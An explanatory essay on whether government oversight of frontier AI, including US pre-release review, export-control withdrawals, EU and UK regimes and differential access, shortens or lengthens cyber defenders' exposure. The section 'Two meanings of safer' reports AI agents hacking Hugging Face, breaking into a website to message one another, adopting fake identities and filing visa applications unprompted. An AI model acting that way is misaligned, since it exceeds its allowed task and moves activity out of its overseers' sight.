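# Does heavier government involvement in frontier AI make systems safer, or does it slow defenders more than attackers?

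## What is in dispute, and what are governments doing?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In 2026 the newest, from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, became good enough at reading and writing software to find flaws in it at scale, and governments began to treat their release as a security question. US officials now examine some of the strongest models before most customers see them. In June an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for all users. The European Commission can now fine developers, and the British government runs a laboratory that tests their products. Security professionals disagree about whether any of this protects computer systems.

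A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone can abuse. An exploit is the code or method that abuses it, and a patch is a change that removes the flaw. Defenders protect systems or people from attack, and range from a hospital's IT staff to the volunteer who maintains an open-source library. Attackers are the criminals, states and others who use a model to break in or cause harm. Developers add safeguards to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The model itself can be trained to refuse. Other safeguards sit outside the model, such as a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. Safeguards don't last long in an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters, because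 anyone with the hardware can run a copy, train the refusals away and leave out the classifier.

### The two claims

Supporters of government involvement start from the speed of attacks. CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* covered a July 2026 event in Washington where Will Loucks, senior director of intelligence at the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, spoke about this. He said that over two years the number of exposed and known vulnerabilities had shot up, attackers had begun to exploit them sooner, and the time from first entry to control of a whole network had shrunk. More attacks do more damage even when they are no cleverer, because defenders have to sort through alerts faster. If a developer releases a better bug-finder to everyone on the same day, attackers gain immediately, while defenders still have to write patches and install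 them on every machine. The exposure window is the time between attackers gaining a capability and defenders finishing the repairs it calls for. At its strongest, the supporters' claim is that a government can shorten that window by holding a model back for a few weeks, learning what it can break, and getting the operators of hospitals and power grids to patch before the public gets access. A company would struggle to do this alone because it lacks classified intelligence about what adversaries are preparing, and it loses customers if it waits while a rival releases a model.

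Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in Barack Obama's White House and now heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit for sharing threat information, argued the opposite to CyberScoop. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, estimates that open-source and foreign models trail the US frontier by four to seven months. "It's not like we're buying ourselves five to ten years," Daniel said, and he doubted that a "small hiccup" for adversaries was worth the burden on law-abiding defenders. The strongest form of this argument is that a hospital cannot use a model that its supplier has withdrawn, while a criminal can still try a jailbreak, a stolen account or an open-weight model. On this view, the restriction lengthens the exposure window that officials want to shorten.

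Some of the testimony that CyberScoop gathered weakens each side's case. Daniel's members report that attackers use AI to work faster and at slightly larger scale, but they have not yet seen the flood of exploitation that analysts predicted, which weakens the argument from urgency. Users of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 complained that safeguards hinder defensive work but said the safeguards do not meaningfully prevent it. For example, Eran Kinsbruner of the security firm Checkmarx said the tool he used would scan files on a local machine but not code in a remote repository, where large companies keep theirs. These users are a few employees of security vendors, one of which, Cato Networks, belongs to OpenAI's scheme for vetted users, so a small hospital's experience could be quite different.

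### Why one capability serves both sides

Developers cannot build a model that only defends, although such a model would end the argument. A hypothetical program that reads image files shows why. Each file opens with a number that gives the length of the data to follow, and the program copies that many bytes into a fixed-size block of memory. If the programmer forgot to check that number, a file with a number too large for the block will make the program overwrite adjacent memory. Someone who chooses the extra bytes carefully may then get the machine to run their own instructions.

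To find this flaw, a model has to read the code, notice the missing check and build a file that triggers the fault. The defender needs that file as much as the attacker does, because automated tools raise many false alarms and a maintainer with little time wants proof that a fault is real before changing working code. Their work differs only at the end, when the defender adds the missing check and the attacker refines the file. Both sides also need to decide which flaws matter most. Eyal Webber Zvik of Cato Networks told CyberScoop that his company uses GPT-5.5 to rank bugs for patching, partly by how exploitable they are, and an intruder choosing a way in would want the same ranking. Even a finished patch helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed, and attack machines whose owners have not yet updated.

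Safeguards screen requests but usually can't detect the purpose behind them, so making them stricter blocks more honest defenders as well as more attackers. Developers have tried to avoid this trade-off through trusted access programmes, which give vetted defenders a capable model earlier than the public or with fewer safeguards. The two main programmes are Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Until the summer of 2026, the companies alone decided who could take part.

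### Two meanings of "safer"

So far "safer" has meant harder to misuse, so that a person with bad intentions gets less help. Officials and researchers also use the word to mean that a model is less likely to do harm when nobody asked for it. Concern about this second kind of safety grew sharply over the summer of 2026. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) listed several cases. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other OpenAI agents broke into a German website in May and used it as a message board for one another. UK AISI reported on an Anthropic model that took on several fake identities. *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (MeriTalk, 2026) adds that between May and August, during testing, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications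 through the State Department's website.

The distinction matters for policy because the two risks have few remedies in common. A rule about which customers may use a model limits misuse but doesn't stop an agent from escaping while its developer is still testing it. A government review that begins when the model is ready for release also comes too late to prevent such an escape. Controls inside the developer's laboratory can reduce that risk, and they need not restrict defenders outside it.

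### Five kinds of involvement

"Government involvement" covers five different activities, and a person can consistently favour one and oppose another.

| Kind | What the government does | An instance |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Examines what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold | UK AISI's evaluations |
| Restricting access | Decides who may use a model, or has it withdrawn | The US export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
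| Licensing release | Forbids release without official permission | China's registration of public chatbots |
| Setting duties for developers | Requires risk plans, security measures, audits or incident reports | The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 |
| Helping defenders directly | Supplies tools, money, staff or coordination for repairs | The US clearinghouse for vulnerabilities |

Testing, restriction and licensing can overlap in practice. Testing takes time, and if the developer waits for the result, its customers wait too, so the test acts as a temporary restriction. If the developer also believes officials will punish it for going ahead without their approval, the test works much like a licence. Most of the American argument in the second half of 2026 has been about whether this has happened.

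### Executive Order 14409

President Trump rescinded his predecessor's main order on AI safety when he took office in January 2025. On 2 June 2026, he privately signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, he had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

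Section 2 of the order is about helping defenders. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of military, national security and civilian federal systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for network defence, was to help get security tools, including access to the strongest models where appropriate, to state and local authorities and to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding vulnerabilities and distributing patches. However, the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for a clearinghouse in the next financial year.

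The clauses on models are in section 3, and they repay a close reading.

Clause 3(a) creates a classified benchmark (a secret set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities) and a threshold. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and others. The tests are secret because publishing them would show adversaries which skills American officials can measure and worry about, and developers could train their models to score well or badly on them. Developers therefore cannot work out for themselves whether their next model will be covered, and agencies share their assessments with them only "as appropriate".

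Under 3(b), agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to select the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The 30-day period runs before release to the trusted partners, not the public, so the first to wait for the government to finish are the vetted defenders whom the early-access schemes exist to serve. The rejected draft allowed up to 90 days, which could have kept the tool from those defenders for as much as two months longer. BGR reports that some in the industry wanted 14 days. The joint choice of partners was also new, since Anthropic and OpenAI had until then picked their own.

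Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves the authority that agencies already hold by law. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers, export control, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

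Section 4 targets attackers rather than models. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing statutes on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Under Section 5, the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer with a grievance about its treatment would have to sue on other grounds.

The Congressional Research Service saw benefits in detecting vulnerabilities earlier, but said the scheme could fall short if a major developer declined to take part, the definition was too narrow, or the review was too brief to find the risk. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive model details and threat data could become targets, a danger that supporters seldom mention. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered the shorter window a "minor win" for industry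 in a largely unchanged text, and wrote that the fear of a voluntary system becoming mandatory remained.

### The unpublished framework and the charge of de facto licensing

The White House says it finished the framework on 1 August but has not published it, so what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes a scheme that covers closed models and exempts open-weight ones. Under the scheme, models stay in secure environments during a 30-day review, and the developer's own employees have only limited use of them. Semafor cites a Politico report that the vetting covers only top-tier products from US developers. If these accounts are right, the framework covers models whose developers can monitor customers and cut off abusive ones, but not the open-weight models that attackers can run unmonitored.

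The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Its complaint, as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, which Bot Mutiny summarised in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the administration claimed exemption for all 30 records that officials found, 60 pages in total. They include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", for which it cited exemptions covering classified material, material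 that another statute keeps secret, and privileged communications within government.

Some critics say the scheme amounts to licensing, meaning that a company needs permission before it can sell. They point to its parts. The NSA decides by a secret test whether a model is covered, and the government may then hold the model for a month and has a say in who gets it next. A developer that would rather skip this process knows that the same administration has already forced models off the market by other means. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, uses the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system". Allen (2026), writing for the plaintiff in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them. Heath (2026), in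 *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order itself already rested on broad executive discretion and sidestepped ordinary rulemaking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

Some reporting supports the inference. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said officials had taken over deciding who gets new models. It also reports that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases. Reed, a columnist at Semafor, concedes that nobody approves drugs or tests cars in secret, but thinks critics want a standard that does not exist yet, because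 the science is too young to certify a model as safe. In Reed's view, the real use of the review is to give the government a head start on offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

The critics are right about the incentives. A company that has watched a rival lose its flagship product will probably wait for official approval, whatever the order calls the process. The critics have much less evidence about practice, because the public cannot read the text and the accounts of how officials use it are anonymous. The scheme also lacks the published criteria, written reasons and route of appeal that make an ordinary licence tolerable to those who need one. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes a similar complaint about the June suspension and recommends that Congress legislate a public process.

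### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The order mostly addresses misuse. By September, the incidents with runaway agents had shifted attention to harm that AI systems cause unprompted, and the administration responded with a second measure. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The accord is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

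Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. Technical controls inside the company monitor what models can do and how they behave in training and in use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for models that enter other people's systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes them if they don't. An independent auditor or evaluator also checks the controls. A committee of independent board members receives reports from both and makes sure the company acts on them. The accord does not appoint an auditor or prescribe a testing method. Trump has called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

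Five days later he created the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult groups including AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its recommendations are due within 120 days, at the start of February 2027. At its first meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton has publicly gone further than the accord, telling an interviewer that developers are responsible if their products hack a website. MeriTalk reports that the Force is considering mandatory incident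 reports.

The Force met the six signatories on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues report that it set frontier developers a deadline of 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The White House statement, as carried in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), is slightly softer. According to the statement, the companies "agreed" to form an internal team and hire an auditor by that date, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. A company that misses either date breaks no law. Minimum standards for internal controls are also due on 31 January, so the auditors will start work a month before there is an agreed minimum to audit against.

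Supporters of binding rules find this inadequate. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also proposed independent safety testing, with government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Several similar bills await the new Congress. Democrats will hold both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

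### Europe, Britain, China and the American states

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, offers a streamlined way to comply. According to Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, the code treats cyber risks and loss of control as systemic risks. It calls for a written safety and security framework and a risk assessment before each new model is released, with outside evaluators if the model may be riskier than those already on the European market. The Act's duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it,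 and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. In the EU, published rules come before intervention, the reverse of the order in the United States.

Britain tests frontier AI models without a statute covering them. UK AISI, founded in 2023 and part of the science ministry, examines models by agreement with their developers, often before release, and publishes some of its findings. It has no legal power to demand a model or to stop one. Its influence depends on its expertise and on continued access to models, which Britain may not fully control. Conner asks, among other questions, whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works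 through agreements with developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Executive Order 14409 gives a consulting role while the NSA makes the designation.

China regulates AI services offered to the public more than the models underlying them. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required providers whose products can sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. For a public chatbot, this comes close to a licence. But the requirement depends on a product's influence over the public, not its skill at finding vulnerabilities, and the measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. Revisions to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added general provisions on AI ethics and risk monitoring. In the American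 debate, China is mostly discussed as the country that would benefit from delay. The Blaze argues that a 30-day pause gives Chinese companies time to steal and catch up. By UK AISI's estimate of the lag, a month is between a seventh and a quarter of the American lead, but the lead would shrink by that much only if development stopped during the review.

The only binding US rules aimed specifically at frontier developers are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but legislators dropped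 that clause before the governor signed. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and creates an Office of AI Transparency, as Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) notes. Illinois has regulated particular uses of AI, limiting it in psychotherapy since 2025 and in hiring since January 2026. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* lists Illinois, California and Colorado among the states building up their own rules. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development at all. Congress had not done so by early December, and none of the three main frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would displace a stricter state law.

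## When does a restriction cost defenders more than attackers?

When a government delays a model, picks its first users or withdraws it, it changes both when defenders can start using the model and when attackers have something as good. How much the restriction helps depends on how far it moves each date and on how long repairs take.

### The exposure window

Let D be the day defenders get a model, R the number of days they then need to find and repair flaws with it, and A the day attackers get an equal capability. Defenders finish on day D + R. If that falls after A, attackers can exploit unrepaired flaws in the meantime, so:

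exposure window = the larger of 0 and D + R − A

Suppose a rule delays defenders by x days and attackers by y days. If the window is already open, its length changes by x − y, so the rule helps only if it delays attackers more than defenders. A rule that delays both sides equally postpones the window without shortening it. If defenders would have finished early, delaying them opens a window only if the delay exceeds their spare time.

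Two examples with invented numbers show how this works. In the first, attackers will get the capability on day 150 from a source the rule can't restrict, such as a foreign open-weight model, and repairs take 90 days once defenders have the model. If the government holds the model for 30 days, defenders finish on day 120, 30 days before attackers get the capability. If it holds the model for 90 days, they finish on day 180 and are exposed for 30 days. A hold of up to 60 days causes no exposure, and each day after that adds a day of it. To end the hold in time, officials would need good estimates of both when attackers will get the capability and how long repairs will take.

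The second example is a staged release. Chosen partners start on day 0, and the developer releases the model to everyone, attackers included, on day 60. Repairs again take 90 days.

| Days of exposure | Partners | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release to all | 90 | 90 |
| Partners on day 0, general release on day 60 | 30 | 90 |
| The same, but an outside source arms attackers on day 30 | 60 | 120 |

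Staging shortens the partners' exposure by 60 days. Outsiders are exposed for 90 days, as they would be under immediate release, but starting two months later. If attackers get the capability from another source on day 30, the partners are still exposed for less time than under immediate release, but outsiders are exposed for 30 days more. Staging therefore harms outsiders only when attackers get the capability before the general release.

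A delay before the partners start reduces their advantage. If the 30-day US review pushed their start to day 30 and general release stayed on day 60, their exposure would double from 30 to 60 days.

The harm to outsiders is probably smaller than the table shows, because not every defender repairs its own software. If the company that makes a hospital's operating system is a partner, the hospital only has to install an update, and its R may be much shorter. But staging does not help with software that the hospital commissioned for itself, unless a partner happens to examine it.

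### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts days, which are a poor measure of harm. Two days in which criminals can shut down a hospital's records matter more than three months in which they can deface its website. Sensible defenders repair the worst flaws first, so the last weeks of a long window may be much less dangerous than the first. The number of flaws matters too, because a team that can repair ten a week will fall behind if a new model finds a hundred.

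*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this backlog. In the model, new flaws appear at a steady rate, and defenders discover each one after a random delay and queue it for repair. Meanwhile, attackers working on a flaw attract others to it, and each attacker leaves after exploiting it. The average number of exploits per flaw before the patch is ready stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare repair capacity, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. If attackers outpace either, a few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many exploits that the average becomes infinite.

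In the paper's numerical example, doubling the AI capability of both attackers and defenders leaves defenders much worse off. Attacker growth starts at 0.15, discovery at 0.25 and spare repair capacity at 0.20, which gives an average of 34 exploits per flaw. After the doubling, spare repair capacity rises to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but attacker growth rises to 0.55. Because attacker growth now exceeds discovery, the average becomes unlimited.

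That result depends on the debatable assumption that AI doubles the rate at which attackers arrive without shortening the time each one takes to exploit the flaw and leave. If AI also halved that time, the same formula would give about seven exploits per flaw, compared with the original 34. The sounder lesson is that a restriction's effect depends on the defender's bottleneck. If a government withholds a model that only finds more flaws, defenders that repair quickly but don't know where their flaws are lose a great deal, while those with a long repair queue lose little.

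The formula also leaves out what attackers learn from patches. When a patch reveals a flaw, the attackers' date A can come soon afterward, even if no attacker has the frontier model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that hospitals and public utilities are vulnerable to such attacks because updates disrupt their work. Restricting the model cannot stop attackers from studying patches, and giving software makers early access may produce more patches for attackers to study.

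*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), models the race between patching and exploitation. If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, 30 per cent more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without those tools, according to CSET's summary. This is because the exploits would work at once, while people would still install patches at the old speed. Installing patches five times faster would cut the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about a quarter. A government that wants to shorten R may therefore do more good by paying for installation than by changing who gets an AI model.

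Repairs also take more than a single day to finish, although the formula assumes otherwise, and an attacker may need only one machine that someone forgot. According to the US National Academies, defenders have to protect everything all the time, while attackers have to succeed only once. If an organisation has 50 machines and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of being up to date, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is out of date. For such an organisation, R should run until the last important repair, which could be long after the average one.

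After getting in, however, an intruder usually has to pass several more defences, and a single detection may be enough to stop them. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models this stage and finds that the odds of a breach depend heavily on how fast defenders detect intruders relative to how fast intruders get past each defence. In its model, a small gain in defenders' relative speed offsets an exponential increase in the number of attacks. Defenders can also slow intruders by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting transfers or locking accounts. None of these measures requires a frontier model, so defenders without access to one can still reduce the damage in the meantime.

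### When both sides get the better model

So far the attackers' capability has been something to delay. A different argument holds that defenders eventually win if both sides keep improving, which would make general release safer than it looks. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, give the standard version. They imagine a system with N flaws, of which attackers find a and defenders find d, each at random. A flaw that defenders have also found is of no use to attackers, so the expected number of usable flaws is:

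a × (N − d) / N

If a system has ten flaws and attackers and defenders put equal effort into finding them, attackers end up, on average, with 0.9 flaws that defenders have missed when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. More effort on both sides helps attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but later helps defenders, because they find nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling, and they applied it to automated bug-finding years before language models could do the job well.

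The illustrative table below uses the same formula to compare access rules, again assuming ten flaws. In the middle column, a new model raises the number of flaws its user finds from one to four. In the right-hand column, a later model raises that number from four to eight.

| Who gets the new model | Usable flaws, model that finds 4 | Usable flaws, model that finds 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.9 | 2.4 |
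| Both sides | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Defenders only | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Attackers only | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Withholding the weaker model from everyone is better than releasing it to everyone, but the reverse is true of the stronger model. Compared with general release, reserving the weaker model for defenders removes 1.8 usable flaws, while a restriction that only attackers evade adds 1.2. With the stronger model, a restriction that works removes only 0.8, and one that only attackers evade adds 3.2. If real systems behave like this, a restriction that attackers might evade becomes a worse choice as models get closer to finding most flaws.

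The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but people who use the same model will probably find many of the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe say would favour defenders. It also assumes that no new flaws appear, but in real systems defenders reach the favourable end of the curve only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them. And it counts a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it, which ignores the repair period R. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies a similar process in the defences of AI systems themselves. It proves that if every open weakness keeps some chance of being found, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them, defenders eventually close a finite set of weaknesses, though this can take a long time.

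Nobody knows where today's software is on the curve. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security writer Bruce Schneier says the outcome will depend on several unknowns, including how many flaws there are and how easy they are to find. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that severe flaws tend to be shallow and that AI will greatly strengthen software in the long run. It also expects a period of acute danger while patches spread slowly and old systems stay in use.

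The curve may also differ between defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the optimistic result holds only if companies invest in defence. Organisations with little money and old systems may stay at the end that favours attackers long after large software companies have left it. The cost of running models could widen the gap. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but warned that well-funded attackers can spend heavily on a few valuable targets while defenders have to search everything they own. A restriction that is harmless on average could therefore still harm a poorly funded defender, such as a rural hospital.

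### Differential access

If the danger is that attackers and defenders get the same model at the same time, the obvious remedy is to give it to defenders first. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) calls this "differential access" and describes three levels. Under "Promote Access", developers spread lower-risk capabilities widely and encourage defenders to adopt them. "Manage Access" controls distribution of medium-risk capabilities and puts some defenders ahead of others. "Deny by Default" covers the highest risks, but even there the paper recommends giving defenders priority so that they can prepare for when adversaries catch up. A blanket hold or withdrawal doesn't give defenders that priority, because it denies them the model too.

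*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a formal game. A developer decides how long defenders will have a new AI model before attackers do, and the two sides then race to fix or exploit each flaw. Attackers must find the flaw and write an exploit. Defenders must find it, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for every user to install it. Each step has a weekly chance of success that depends on the AI model.

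The rates for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders in April 2026, show why a head start matters. If both sides have the model, attackers need about seven weeks on average to produce an exploit, while defenders need about ten to ship a patch. If attackers have only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, they need nearly twelve weeks, so the typical patch ships before the exploit is ready.

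In the game, upgrading both sides from OpenAI's older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview barely helped defenders. Their losses fell from 13.8 units to 13.2, and attacks became more frequent. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had the older Claude model, defenders' losses fell to 9.5. The best head start was 24 weeks when the game had two flaws and 12 weeks when it had one. Landolt and colleagues warn against reading this result as a precise duration.

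The case for giving defenders a head start is stronger than the case for any particular length. Five expert personas, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly success rates from test scores. A head start remained the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations that varied those estimates, but every simulation assumed that attackers can get the new model only when the developer releases it, and that there is a single defender, who always has access. The game therefore leaves out the outside source and the excluded hospital, the two factors that turned a 90-day window into a 120-day one in the staged-release example. It also assumes that waiting harms only the developer. Including harm to outsiders would probably shorten the best head start.

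Early evidence from Anthropic's Project Glasswing fits the basic prediction. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared participating firms with Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The probability that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70 per cent at the participating firms, relative to the Chinese ones. However, Anthropic chose the participants, and Mosk could not see whether users installed the patches.

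Who counts as a defender then becomes the main practical question. Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, a body the large developers support, told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are especially at risk, because automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled intruders used to ignore. These operators are also unlikely to be among the first partners, because developers tend to choose partners whose software is widely used. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, consider the company programmes too limited and want the federal government to set up its own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends the argument to countries. Another government's export decision, over which a state has no say, can cut off its defenders'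 access to frontier models even when its adversaries have them.

Limiting a model to a few users also makes its benefits harder to check. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell whether a closed model has reduced the total work of securing software or moved it to the people who maintain the code. It favours wider access for verified defenders, with monitoring. That would lower D for more people, but each added account gives attackers another chance to get in.

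### Adaptation buffers

Differential access shortens the window by bringing D forward. Defenders can also start work before they have the model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer", which is the period between learning what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and the day attackers can do it. The buffer ends on day A but can begin before day D.

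Toner's argument rests on the falling cost of reaching a given level of AI capability. The first model to reach a certain level of hacking skill may need a world-class computing cluster, but within a couple of years a similar model may run on a good home computer. A government that tries to keep that level of skill from everyone would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. Toner therefore rejects indefinite restriction but supports modest delays if governments and companies use the time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already urged governments to reduce the harm a capability does after it spreads, as well as trying to control its spread.

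Much of the work Toner suggests does not require access to the new model. Governments can warn infrastructure operators, help them change their security practices and plan for recovery after a major attack. This work can continue while a model is on hold, which weakens the critics' assumption that defenders make no progress until they get access. But if officials do little beyond holding the model, and nobody else prepares, a hold that delays defenders and attackers equally only postpones the same period of vulnerability.

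Toner gives two ways to lengthen a buffer: delaying the spread of the capability and forecasting it earlier. Forecasting has the advantage of taking no tools away from defenders, and Meserole's testimony suggests it can work. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87 per cent by early 2026. Leading public models scored about 80 per cent, and Mythos Preview scored 93. Predicting a test score is easier than predicting when a criminal will be able to shut down a water plant, but operators don't need an exact date to start replacing old equipment.

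Governments have sometimes treated the present as such a buffer. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, reports that on 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged company boards to act within "months, not years". Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short for changes on this scale if AI advances very quickly.

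A buffer can also end without a new model release. Toner raises the possibility that someone will find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) grants that access restrictions gain time, but argues that much of the offensive capability comes from the software that directs a model's work and gives it tools. Once somebody publishes that software, attackers can attach it to a model they already have, and day A arrives early, while some defenders are still waiting for access.

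## Does government testing before release justify the wait?

A government review that holds a model for 30 days can delay defenders' use of it by up to 30 days. The review can make up for that delay only if testers find something and somebody acts on it. If the findings shorten repairs by s days, the length of an exposure window that is already open changes by x − y − s days, where x and y are still the delays to defenders and attackers. If the hold delays both sides equally, any reduction in repair time shortens the window. If it delays defenders by 30 days and attackers not at all, the findings must shorten repairs by 30 days to keep the window from growing. Testers can also increase y without a hold by finding a flaw in a safeguard that the developer then fixes.

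### What the testers do

CAISI and UK AISI test capability, safeguards and behaviour, and each kind of test needs a different set-up. To measure capability, testers try to find the most a skilled attacker could get out of a model, so UK AISI switches off the developer's classifiers. To test safeguards, they leave the protections on and try to get past them. To test behaviour, they give an agent a task and check whether it stays within the task's limits.

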